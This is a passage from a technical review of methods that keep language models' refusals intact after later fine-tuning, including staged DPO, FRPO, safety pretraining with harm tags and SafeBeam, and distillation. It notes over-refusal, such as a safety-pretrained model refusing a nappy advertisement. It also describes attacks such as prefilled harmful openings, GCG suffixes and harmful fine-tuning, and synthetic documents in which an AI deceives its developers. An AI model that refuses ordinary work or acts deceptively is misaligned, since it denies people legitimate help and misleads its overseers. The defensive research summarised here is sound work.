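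They trained three models that other people had already modified to remove refusals. They compared the full method with ordinary DPO and three partial versions to separate the effects of its parts. All the methods used the same examples and the same number of updates, except that Staged-Competence used fewer updates on Yi. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over three safety tests and three training seeds. The last column gives ASR, averaged over the models, when an attacker supplies the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer.

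| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 45.3% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 40.8% |
| Gradual access, one stage | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 33.2% |
| Three stages, random order within each | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 34.9% |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 22.6% |

Staged-Competence did best with every model. On average, it reduced harmful answers to 9.9%, compared with 23.5% for ordinary DPO. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed below 2%, and MMLU scores were 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than with ordinary DPO. The trained models also assigned much lower probabilities to unsafe text well beyond the start of an answer, which could explain why they were more resistant when the opening of an answer was supplied.

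It is less clear that the easy-to-hard order caused the improvement. Gradual access also changes how often the model sees each example. If $d$ is an example's position in its group, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, it becomes available after a fraction $d^2$ of the updates. With random sampling from the available examples, its number of appearances relative to the average is

$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}} = 2(1-d).$$

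The easiest tenth of each group therefore appears about 19 times as often as the hardest tenth. Part of the benefit could come from this change in proportions. Training on the examples equally often but in random order would test this, as would training from hard to easy, but Kumar and colleagues report neither experiment.

The benefit was also small when the models kept their original safety training, because they already refused nearly all the test requests. The largest change was on SORRY-Bench, where Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.7% to 3.8%. Staged-Competence improved robustness to harmful prompts, but the researchers did not fine-tune any of the finished models on a new task, so its effect on safety erosion is unknown.

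### Training refusals to withstand later updates

Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO) addresses safety erosion directly. Instead of changing the order of the data, it changes what the model learns in the safety stage so that later stages do less damage. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, train a model $\pi$ to earn a high reward even after the worst small change to its answers:

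$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{Q:\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to request $x$, $Q$ is the model after later fine-tuning, and $\rho$ is now the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $\pi$ that the method prepares for. The full objective also penalises moving too far from the model as it was before safety training.

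Trying every possible $Q$ would be impossible, but the inner problem has an exact solution. For a suitable $\lambda$, it amounts to maximising

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big].$$

The number $\lambda$ now controls how much weight bad answers get in training, and smaller values give them more. As $\lambda$ grows, the expression approaches the ordinary average reward.

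Suppose model A always earns a reward of 0.8, while model B earns 0.9 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest. B has the higher average, 0.81, but with $\lambda=0.2$, A scores 0.80 on the new objective and B scores 0.44. If fine-tuning made B's bad answers three times as common (a shift with a KL divergence of about 0.15), B's average reward would fall to 0.63, whereas A has no bad answers that fine-tuning could make more common.

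Sabbaghi and colleagues implemented the objective by modifying the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. They trained Mistral and Qwen2.5 7B models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca or on grade-school mathematics. After fine-tuning, models trained using FRPO with $\lambda=0.2$ refused more often on HarmBench than those trained using ordinary GRPO, and their answers scored as less harmful on StrongReject. Safety still declined, especially when Mistral was fine-tuned on mathematics. FRPO also did better than GRPO across 48 combinations of data, learning rate and other settings.

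Mistral's mathematics score rose from 48.7% to 56.2% with FRPO and from 48.4% to 55.5% with GRPO, so the models did not keep their safety simply by learning less. After later reinforcement learning for helpfulness, however, smaller values of $\lambda$ preserved more safety but slightly reduced helpfulness. The main Alpaca test was fairly gentle because it used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a twentieth of the rate in the 2023 experiments.

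The researchers recommend choosing $\lambda$ by dividing the standard deviation of the reward by $\sqrt{2\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the KL divergence. With a standard deviation of 0.07 and divergences of 0.02 to 0.3, the formula gives values from 0.35 down to 0.09, a range that includes 0.2, the value that worked best. But they measured the divergence per token, while the theory uses the divergence of whole answers. For a 100-token answer, 0.02 per token adds up to 2, and the formula then gives 0.035, which is lower than any value they tested. So although the theory explains why bad answers should get extra weight, the formula isn't a reliable way to choose the amount.

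FRPO also reduced forgetting of mathematics. The researchers trained a Qwen model on mathematics with different values of $\lambda$, then fine-tuned each version on code. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500. The figures after code training are averages over three runs.

| Method | Before code training | After code training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% |
| FRPO, $\lambda=10$ | 73.0% | 44.5% |
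| FRPO, $\lambda=4$ | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| FRPO, $\lambda=2$ | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| FRPO, $\lambda=1$ | 73.0% | 63.1% |
| FRPO, $\lambda=0.5$ | 73.4% | 53.6% |
| FRPO, $\lambda=0.2$ | 73.4% | 59.3% |
| FRPO, $\lambda=0.1$ | 71.6% | 54.6% |

The best version kept 22 percentage points more accuracy than GRPO, while both scored about 62% on a coding test. The results fall at $\lambda = 0.5$ and rise again at $\lambda = 0.2$. The three runs repeated only the code training, so differences between the original mathematics runs may explain the dip.

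A user can combine FRPO with replay. When the researchers mixed newly generated answers to 5% of the safety prompts into the grade-school mathematics data, FRPO preserved more safety than GRPO with the same kind of replay.

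## Introducing safety data during pretraining

Every training order in the previous section started from a pretrained model. Some researchers instead change the pretraining text, expecting that behaviors a model learns alongside language will be harder to undo with later fine-tuning. Each version of the data needs its own pretraining run, so most of these experiments use small models.

### Four changes to the pretraining text

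Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, developed the approach that several later studies build on. They gave each document a harm score from 0 (safe) to 5, taking the higher of two scores, one from a language model and one from a smaller classifier. They then used the scores to change the text in four ways:

- *Filtering* keeps only the documents that score 0.
- *Rewriting* turns documents that score 1 to 3 into text that keeps the facts but explains the danger. A web page of lynching postcards, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
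- *Adding refusals* turns documents that score 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. The researchers also rewrote these dialogues as articles, which they call moral education.
- *Tagging* keeps harmful text but inserts a special marker at random points, about 50 times in a 1,000-token passage. The model learns to expect the marker in harmful text.

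The rewritten documents alone came to about 100 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 8B wrote them.

The tags also enable a decoding method called SafeBeam. Ordinary beam search builds several candidate answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. At each step, SafeBeam also calculates how likely each candidate is to continue with the harm tag, and discards the most likely half before choosing among the rest. Suppose one continuation has a probability of 40% and a 30% chance of being followed by the tag, while another has a probability of 10% and a 1% chance of the tag. Beam search would rank the first higher, but SafeBeam would discard it. This protection works only if whoever runs the model uses SafeBeam.

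### Attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics

Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data, using the same architecture and settings. They then gave every model the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, but added some tagged examples for the tagged models. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, and measured ASR on four sets of harmful requests. From the third row of the table onwards, each row adds one change to the row above. The capability column shows the average across nine benchmarks.

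| Pretraining data | ASR after GSM8K | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents that score 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | – |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Tags added | 8.4% | – |

Filtering out harmful text, without any other change, made the model less safe after fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Each of the other changes lowered the attack success rate. Capability scores hardly changed, so the safer models weren't just worse at answering questions.

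According to the paper, all the models had an ASR near zero before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the standard model's ASR but raised the safety-pretrained model's only marginally. These claims are not quite consistent, because the standard model must have started at about 10% to reach 38.8% by nearly quadrupling. The 8.4% figure also appears to depend on SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding and no tags, the best model reached 20.0%, about half the standard model's rate.

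The models received identical instruction tuning, so differences in the alignment stage cannot be the cause. But the safety-pretrained models saw far more safety data in total, and no standard model received the same amount later. The experiment therefore shows that adding safety data helps, but it does not show whether pretraining is the best stage at which to add it.

One comparison tests placement more directly. When the researchers introduced the tags only during instruction tuning, ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K was about 30%, compared with about 8% when they tagged the pretraining text. However, the model with late tags was also pretrained on standard data, without the rewritten documents or refusals. These must account for some of the difference, since they lowered ASR to 20.0% without any tags.

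The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SafeLM, the model Maini and colleagues released, scored 88.7% for helpfulness on 300 everyday requests, compared with 93.7% for the paper's own standard model. In one case, SafeLM refused to write an advertisement for nappies because the product was for children. The two models had different instruction tuning, which could account for some of the gap.

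### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same interventions and model size but varied when the interventions began. They pretrained each model on 600 billion tokens. Three models saw only filtered text until the interventions began, then the mixture with rewritten documents, refusals and, in one version of the experiment, tags. A fourth model saw only filtered text throughout.

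| Start of interventions | Tokens of filtered text | Tokens of mixture with interventions | Average capability | TriviaQA | Average without TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Never | 600 billion | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% | 41.1% |

Sam and colleagues conclude that introducing safety data earlier doesn't reduce capability and may slightly improve it. Most of the apparent improvement comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Without it, the four averages are within one percentage point of each other. Rewritten documents may preserve facts that filtering removes, but TriviaQA scores in Maini and colleagues' experiment were slightly lower with rewritten documents than without them.

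For ordinary decoding, the researchers sampled each token from the ten most probable. The models that started receiving safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, both after pretraining and after instruction tuning. The model trained only on filtered text was the least safe after pretraining, which agrees with the earlier finding about filtering.

The paper is inconsistent about the most important test, ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Its abstract recommends introducing safety data after 20% to 60% of pretraining and says the benefits are clearest after benign fine-tuning. The caption of the relevant graph favours 0% or 20%, and the main text favours roughly 20%. Starting at 20% has the best support because all three passages include it, but they conflict on whether starting at 60% is better than starting immediately. The size of the differences is also unclear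 because the paper reports ASR only in graphs without printed values.

With SafeBeam, starting at 0% gave the lowest ASR at all three stages. This makes sense because SafeBeam relies on accurate predictions of the harm tag, and an earlier start gives the model more training on it. Sam and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to separate safe from harmful text using each model's activations, and it worked best on the model that had seen tags from the beginning. Yet that model wasn't the safest with ordinary decoding, so a clearer internal distinction between safe and harmful text doesn't guarantee more refusals.

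SafeBeam gave a different result against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request so that the model will comply. The models that started at 20% or 60% resisted GCG much better than the other two. With ordinary decoding, the starting point made no noticeable difference to how well the models resisted it.

Introducing safety data earlier in pretraining slightly reduced over-refusal on Alpaca requests with ordinary decoding. With SafeBeam, it slightly increased over-refusal, although more of the remaining answers were helpful. Few Alpaca requests look dangerous, so these results provide little evidence about the borderline requests that models most often refuse by mistake.

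### Timing or amount

Models that start earlier also see more safety data. The model that started at 0% trained on the mixture with interventions for 2.5 times as many tokens as the one that started at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this confound but argue that timing must matter too, because more intervention data did not consistently make the models safer.

That argument only rules out that more safety data is always better. A moderate amount could be best regardless of when the model sees it. In later fine-tuning, *DataRx* and Fang and colleagues both found that ASR could rise again as the share of safety data grew. With SafeBeam, the model that had seen the most tagged text was the safest on ordinary harmful requests, but not the most resistant to GCG. Its safety on ordinary requests could be due to the amount of tagged text as easily as to the timing.

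All three models with interventions finished pretraining on the same mixture, so the differences between them can't come from the data used at the end of pretraining. Separating the effect of timing from that of amount would require training each model on the same safety examples, the same number of times, at different points in pretraining.

Sam and colleagues suggest that early safety data might interfere with learning basic language and leave the model with superficial rules, while later data can build on concepts the model already has. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

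### Documents about how AI systems behave

Pretraining text also describes AI systems, in news, research and fiction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions influence a model's own choices. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. For some models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision, such as whether to deceive its developers. The AI system chooses the aligned action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in another.

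The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often each model chose the misaligned one. This *misalignment rate* is not an ASR, because the scenarios don't involve requests for harmful content. Random guessing would give a rate of about 50%.

Every model went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by direct preference optimization. The table gives misalignment rates on the 2,671 scenarios for which the researchers had also generated documents. The last column gives the rates when the model was instructed by system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

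| Pretraining data | Synthetic tokens | After pretraining | After post-training | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0 | 45% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 0 | 31% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned examples in mid-training only | 0.5 billion | – | 24.2% | 13.8% |
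| Aligned examples after mid-training | 0.5 billion | – | 15.2% | 9.4% |

The aligned examples had a large effect that persisted through post-training. The effect extended to the 1,503 scenarios that the documents didn't cover, where the rate after pretraining fell from 40% to 6%. These scenarios came from a different source, a textbook, but had the same format.

The evidence that misaligned examples cause misalignment is weaker. Adding them raised the misalignment rate only from 45% to 51%, both close to chance, and had no effect on the textbook scenarios. After post-training, the model that had seen them throughout was better aligned than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to correct. Maini and colleagues explain the failure of filtering in a similar way.

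Aligned examples were also effective when added late. The model in the last row had the same ordinary pretraining and mid-training as the unfiltered one, then trained on another billion tokens, half of them aligned examples and half a repeat of earlier data. With the system prompt, it matched the model that had trained on 11 times as many aligned examples throughout training, and without the prompt it was two points worse. It also did better than the model that trained on the same number of aligned tokens during mid-training. Its aligned examples came later and were far more concentrated, at 50% of the text instead of 1%, so either factor could explain this advantage.

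Adding aligned examples late also reduced capability less than including them throughout. The average over seven benchmarks was 49% for the unfiltered model, 45% with aligned examples throughout, and 47% for both late versions. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, at about $35,000 each, and caution that they can't tell how much the scores would vary between runs.

### Testing the pull of pretraining

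Elasticity theory claims that pretraining has a lasting influence on a model's behaviour, so fine-tuning on unrelated data should move the model back towards its pretraining behaviour. Tice and colleagues tested this by training the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. According to the theory, misalignment should have risen from about 35% towards 45% in the unfiltered model and from about 27% towards 51% in the model with misaligned examples. It should have fallen from about 13% towards 9% in the model with aligned examples.

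The models generally stayed at the misalignment rates they had reached by the end of post-training, whatever their pretraining data. The model pretrained with misaligned examples provides the strongest evidence against elasticity, since its rate had the furthest to move.

Tice and colleagues conclude that alignment from pretraining withstands benign fine-tuning. Their result supports this but doesn't show that aligned pretraining makes a model retain its behaviour better, because the other models retained theirs too. The test may also have been too mild. The multiple-choice questions had already appeared in mid-training and post-training, and their format resembled that of the scenarios, so they may have acted partly as replay. The researchers didn't measure refusals, which may erode more easily than choices between two written options.

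Aligned pretraining did not protect the models from harmful fine-tuning. All four main models began giving misaligned answers on unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. No version of the pretraining data made the models consistently more resistant.

### Regular safety judgements

Li and colleagues argue that making the pretraining text safe isn't enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into harmful answers. They showed this with small models trained on invented drugs and medical outcomes. They classed a statement that a drug causes heart failure as a harmless warning, but classed naming a drug in answer to a question about how to cause heart failure as harmful.

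Even after the researchers removed all the harmful statements, the model could work out the answers from the warnings. It refused direct requests at first, but after benign fine-tuning it answered 43.2% of the harmful questions. When the researchers instead rewrote the harmful statements with a warning, the rate was 62.0%. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

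Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, teaches a model to check text as it writes:

1. Divide each pretraining document into segments of up to 100 words.
2. Use a small safety classifier to label each segment as safe or unsafe, with the type of harm if it is unsafe.
3. Insert the label after the segment.
4. End the text after an unsafe label, so that the model learns to stop there.

They use the same labels during instruction tuning, where the model labels the user's request before answering. In Maini and colleagues' method, a tag could appear anywhere in a harmful passage. Here each label applies to the segment just before it, so the model can use the labels with ordinary decoding.

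Li and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with and without the labels, then instruction-tuned each model both with and without them. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models complied with under two attacks. In one, the attacker supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. In the other, the attacker used GCG on requests from the AdvBench dataset.

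| Labels in pretraining | Labels in instruction tuning | Supplied opening | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the protection came from the labels in instruction tuning. Labels in pretraining had no benefit on their own, but adding them to the labels in instruction tuning more than halved the remaining failures. One reason is that the model with pretraining labels recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for the model with only instruction-tuning labels. It also raised slightly more false alarms. The gap narrowed in larger models, which learned more from the labels in instruction tuning.

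After benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model trained with early labels and the one trained with late labels were both robust. Early placement made a difference only after harmful fine-tuning, when the model trained with late labels quickly stopped labelling.

These results relied on two safeguards that a company running the model could apply. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of the original instruction examples into the fine-tuning data, a small amount of replay, and made each answer begin with the marker that opens a safety judgement. Without these safeguards, the ASR of the model with early labels rose from 0% to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. They did not report the same test for the model with late labels, so it is unclear whether early labels would better protect a model that anyone can download and fine-tune.

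### Transferring safety to a standard model

If safety from pretraining is unusually durable, a developer might be able to transfer it to a model that never had safety pretraining. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried this using SafeLM as the teacher and SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size, as the student. They used *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. The training loss is

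$$\mathcal{L} = 0.7\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\Big] + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{instr}},$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token $t$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{instr}}$ is the ordinary loss on instruction data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely. Suppose the student gives equal probability to a harmful continuation and a refusal, while the teacher gives them 1% and 99%. The divergence is 1.61. If the student lowers the harmful continuation to 5%, it falls to 0.04.

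In *off-policy* distillation, the student trains on answers the teacher generated. A safe teacher rarely generates the start of a harmful answer, so the student gets little training in recovering from one. In *on-policy* distillation, the teacher can correct mistakes in the student's own answers.

The table shows average ASR on four sets of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Capability is the average score on four benchmarks before fine-tuning.

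| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| On-policy, teacher without safety pretraining | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| Off-policy, SafeLM as teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| On-policy, SafeLM as teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

The student trained on-policy by SafeLM kept much more of its safety after fine-tuning than the other students, without losing capability. The benefit depended on both the teacher and the method. On-policy distillation did not help when the teacher had only ordinary safety training, and SafeLM did not help as an off-policy teacher. Before fine-tuning, SafeLM's off-policy student was almost as safe as its on-policy student, so a test at release would not have revealed the difference.

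The method also worked with larger students from another model family, but less well. After fine-tuning, ASR was 11.6% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 11.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 18.7% and 16.7% when the models had received ordinary safety training.

SafeLM's low capability probably comes from aspects of its pretraining unrelated to safety, although Shang and colleagues attribute it to a trade-off with safety pretraining. Maini and colleagues' model trained on unfiltered web text scored only 27.4% on the MMLU knowledge test, about the same as their safety-pretrained models, while SmolLM2 scores 49.6%. These other differences in pretraining could also affect ASR after fine-tuning, so the large gap in ASR between SafeLM and SmolLM2 doesn't isolate the effect of safety pretraining.

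The student did not inherit all of its teacher's robustness. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the student was no safer than the model with ordinary safety training, while SafeLM's ASR was still only 23.2%. The researchers didn't measure over-refusal, which matters because Li and colleagues found that SafeLM refuses some ordinary requests.

These results show that a model can gain some of this durability without seeing safety data early in its own training, but not whether any model in the process needs early safety data. The researchers didn't test continuing SmolLM2's pretraining directly on the rewritten documents, refusals and moral education that helped to produce SafeLM. This is worth trying because Tice and colleagues succeeded with a billion tokens at the end of training, and because it would need neither a safety-pretrained teacher nor a new pretraining run.

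## Dividing a fixed data budget between pretraining and post-training

Sam and colleagues' experiment could not separate the effect of the timing of safety data from the effect of its amount. A cleaner test fixes the total number of target examples and varies how they are divided between pretraining and a dedicated stage afterwards. The closest experiments so far use music, chemistry and ordinary instructions in place of safety data.

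### A pipeline with three stages

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained language models in three stages:

1. Pretraining on C4, a large collection of web text, sometimes with target data mixed in.
2. Post-training on the target data.
3. Later fine-tuning on a different dataset, which makes the model forget some of the target data.

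The researchers tested four pipelines. Two used MusicPile, which contains written music and text about music, as the target data, and either chemistry or instructions as the later data. The other two used FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers, as the target data, and either chemistry or music as the later data. Most models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. They repeated part of the work with 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 20 billion tokens.

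They measured loss on held-out text, because models this small score close to chance on most tasks. The *immediate loss* is the loss on the target data after the second stage, and the *retained loss* is the loss on the same data after the third stage.

The *early fraction* is the share of the target dataset that the model sees during pretraining. Feng and colleagues set it to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Their target data was 30, 150 or 300 million tokens of music, and the later task was chemistry. Even all 300 million tokens made up only about 3% of the pretraining tokens.

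### Adding exposure or moving it

In the first comparison, all models trained on the full target dataset after pretraining, regardless of how much of it they had seen in pretraining, repeating it until their held-out loss stopped improving. The immediate loss was nearly the same for every early fraction. After fine-tuning on chemistry, however, models with a larger early fraction had a lower retained loss. They had also seen more target data in total, so this comparison has the same weakness as Sam and colleagues' experiment.

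The second comparison held the total amount of target data fixed, so every model saw each target token exactly once. With 300 million tokens and an early fraction of 0.25, for example, a model saw 75 million tokens during pretraining and the other 225 million afterwards. Moving data earlier now made the immediate loss worse, because less was left for the dedicated stage, but it still lowered the retained loss for all three dataset sizes. This is the best evidence that timing matters independently of the amount of data.

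The best early fraction is less clear. Feng and colleagues write that the retained loss fell consistently as the early fraction rose, which would make 1 the best value, but also that the best value lies between the extremes. The two statements can't both be true of the retained loss alone, and the paper gives the results only as graphs. An intermediate value makes sense for a developer who cares about both losses, since a model with an early fraction of 1 gets no dedicated stage.

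The fixed-total comparison also used a single learning rate for the chemistry stage, and the paper doesn't report how well those models learned chemistry. Some of them may have retained more of what they learned about music because they learned less chemistry. In separate experiments, the researchers tried many learning rates and compared the Pareto fronts. Early exposure gave a better combination of retained loss and loss on the later task in all four pipelines, but these runs added exposure instead of moving it earlier.

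### How equal losses can hide different retention

Two models can make the same predictions with different weights, and later training may change only some of those weights. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both initially 0. The target loss is $\tfrac12(a+b-2)^2$, and the loss for both the general data and the later task is $\tfrac12a^2$.

Training on the target data alone moves $a$ and $b$ equally, because they have the same gradient, and stops at $a=b=1$. Training on general and target data together ends at $a=0$ and $b=2$. Both models have zero target loss, and the second also has zero general loss. The later task then moves $a$ to 0 in the first model, raising its target loss to 0.5, but leaves the second unchanged. Unlike the one-parameter example, whose result doesn't depend on its training history, this model has many solutions with the same target loss, and the data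 mixture determines which one training finds.

Feng and colleagues observed this pattern across many training settings. When they compared pairs of models that differed only in early exposure, the immediate losses were often almost equal, but the model with early exposure often had a much lower retained loss. A developer choosing between the two at release would see no reason to prefer that model.

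They also looked for the effect in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They couldn't change its pretraining, so they used the pretrained model's loss on each post-training example to estimate how familiar it already was. After further training on 52 million tokens of chemistry, the post-trained model forgot familiar examples less. When comparing examples with similar losses before the chemistry training, they found that it forgot the unfamiliar ones about four times as much as the familiar ones. This is only a correlation, and the model may have forgotten familiar examples less because they contain more ordinary language, which chemistry text also reinforces.

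### Replay, dropout and larger models

In the two-parameter example, adding general data to the second stage would also lead to $a=0$ and $b=2$, given enough training, so replay should provide some of the same protection as early exposure. Feng and colleagues tested this by making 1% of the post-training data general web text, though their replay protects general ability rather than refusals. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) describes this kind of replay as regularization that adds the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss, which is another weighted sum.

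The researchers separately tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that the model relies less on any one of them. In models with 135 million parameters, replay and dropout each improved retention, with or without early exposure, and the best results came from combining one of them with early exposure.

In the 1-billion-parameter models, dropout still improved retention of the target data but often made the models worse at predicting general text. Replay had little effect on retention, even at 10%. Mixing in general data therefore can't be the only reason early exposure works, because replay alone should then have helped these larger models too.

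Early exposure to instruction data had mixed results at this size. When the target was FLAN, it helped the model keep its general ability but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between retained loss and the later task. It did improve the trade-off when the target was the Tulu 3 post-training mixture and the later data was music. This experiment is the closest to refusal training because the Tulu 3 mixture includes some safety data, but the paper reports only the loss on the whole mixture.

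### Why a small early share might be enough

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a two-layer linear network, whose output is $W_1W_2x$ for an input $x$. They divide what the network can learn into three kinds of *feature*, each of which is a direction in the input with a strength that the network has to learn:

- *Shared features* have the same correct strength in all three stages.
- *Conflicting features* appear in all three stages, but the target data requires a different strength from the other two.
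- *Specialized features* appear only in the target data.

A network that starts with very small weights learns strong features first. Let $s$ be the learned strength of a specialized feature whose correct strength is 1, and let $p$ be the share of target data in pretraining. The feature appears only in that share of the data, so its loss is $\tfrac12p(s-1)^2$. Because $s$ is the product of a weight in each layer, training with very small steps changes it at the rate

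$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2p\,s\,(1-s).$$

Growth is slow while $s$ is tiny and then speeds up, which produces a threshold. The table shows $s$ after 1,000 units of pretraining time when it starts at 0.000001.

| Target data in pretraining | Learned strength |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000001 |
| 0.3% | 0.0004 |
| 0.5% | 0.02 |
| 0.7% | 0.55 |
| 1% | 0.998 |

Doubling the share from 0.5% to 1% takes the feature from almost absent to almost fully learned. A stronger feature or a longer pretraining run would need a smaller share.

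The later task then does not change the feature, because the task's inputs have no component in the feature's direction and the gradient there is zero. But the later task does train a conflicting feature towards a different strength. According to the theory, a model without early exposure can fit the target data only by changing conflicting features, and it loses those changes in the third stage.

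This argument has a serious gap when the total amount of target data is fixed. The theorem treats the 0.000001 in the first row as exactly zero, and a feature with zero strength can never grow. Starting from 0.000001, 10 units of post-training on target data alone would bring the feature to 0.998, the same strength it reaches after 1,000 units of pretraining with a 1% share, which use the same amount of target data. The linear network therefore gives no reason to prefer early placement under a fixed budget, so it can't explain the paper's most important result.

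The formal assumptions also contradict each other. For a model with early exposure to learn a specialized feature of strength $\beta$ before a conflicting one, the paper requires

$$p\beta > (1-p)\,c_{\text{general}} + p\,c_{\text{target}},$$

where $c_{\text{general}}$ and $c_{\text{target}}$ are the conflicting feature's correct strengths in the two kinds of data. Its other assumptions make $c_{\text{target}}$ more than twice $\beta$. The right side is then larger than $2p\beta$, so no share satisfies the condition.

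Even if the condition could hold, the theorem would only show that early exposure reduces the *increase* in loss. Suppose the specialized feature has a strength of 1 and the conflicting feature has a strength of 4 in the target data and 1 elsewhere. In the paper's idealised version, the model with early exposure never learns the conflicting feature, so its squared error on the target data is $4^2=16$ both before and after the later task. Without early exposure, the error rises from 1 to 10, so the model with early exposure forgets nothing but still ends with the higher error. *Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), a thesis on the same experiments, more cautiously calls the theory "a mechanistic illustration".

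### When to move target data earlier

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) asked whether a company with a small specialist dataset should use it in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, of which specialist data made up between 0% and 5%. Each specialist dataset had about 300 million tokens, so a 5% share meant repeating it about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the specialist data until its held-out loss stopped improving.

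| Specialist data | Reduction in final loss | Reduction in pretraining tokens needed | Gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75-fold | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56-fold | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40-fold | 23% |

The larger model in the last column had no specialist data in its pretraining. On proofs, the smaller model did better than it did.

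Early exposure helped more when the specialist data was unlike the rest of the pretraining text. In a translation experiment with smaller models, the gain rose from about 2% to 5% as the researchers reduced the share of Japanese in the ordinary pretraining text from 10% to 0.1%. Replaying general data during fine-tuning, at a 10% share, helped a model without early exposure, but that model still did worse than one with early exposure and no replay.

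Baek and colleagues suggest that the surrounding general data keeps a model from memorising the specialist examples. Enough repetition still causes overfitting, which they describe with the formula

$$L_{\text{test}}(T) = A\,T^{-b} + C + G\,T^{g},$$

where $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $b$ and $g$ are positive. The first two terms are the training loss, which falls, and the last is the gap between test and training loss, which grows. In short runs of under 30 billion tokens, a 10% share of specialist data worked best. At 200 billion tokens, the best shares were between 2% and 5%.

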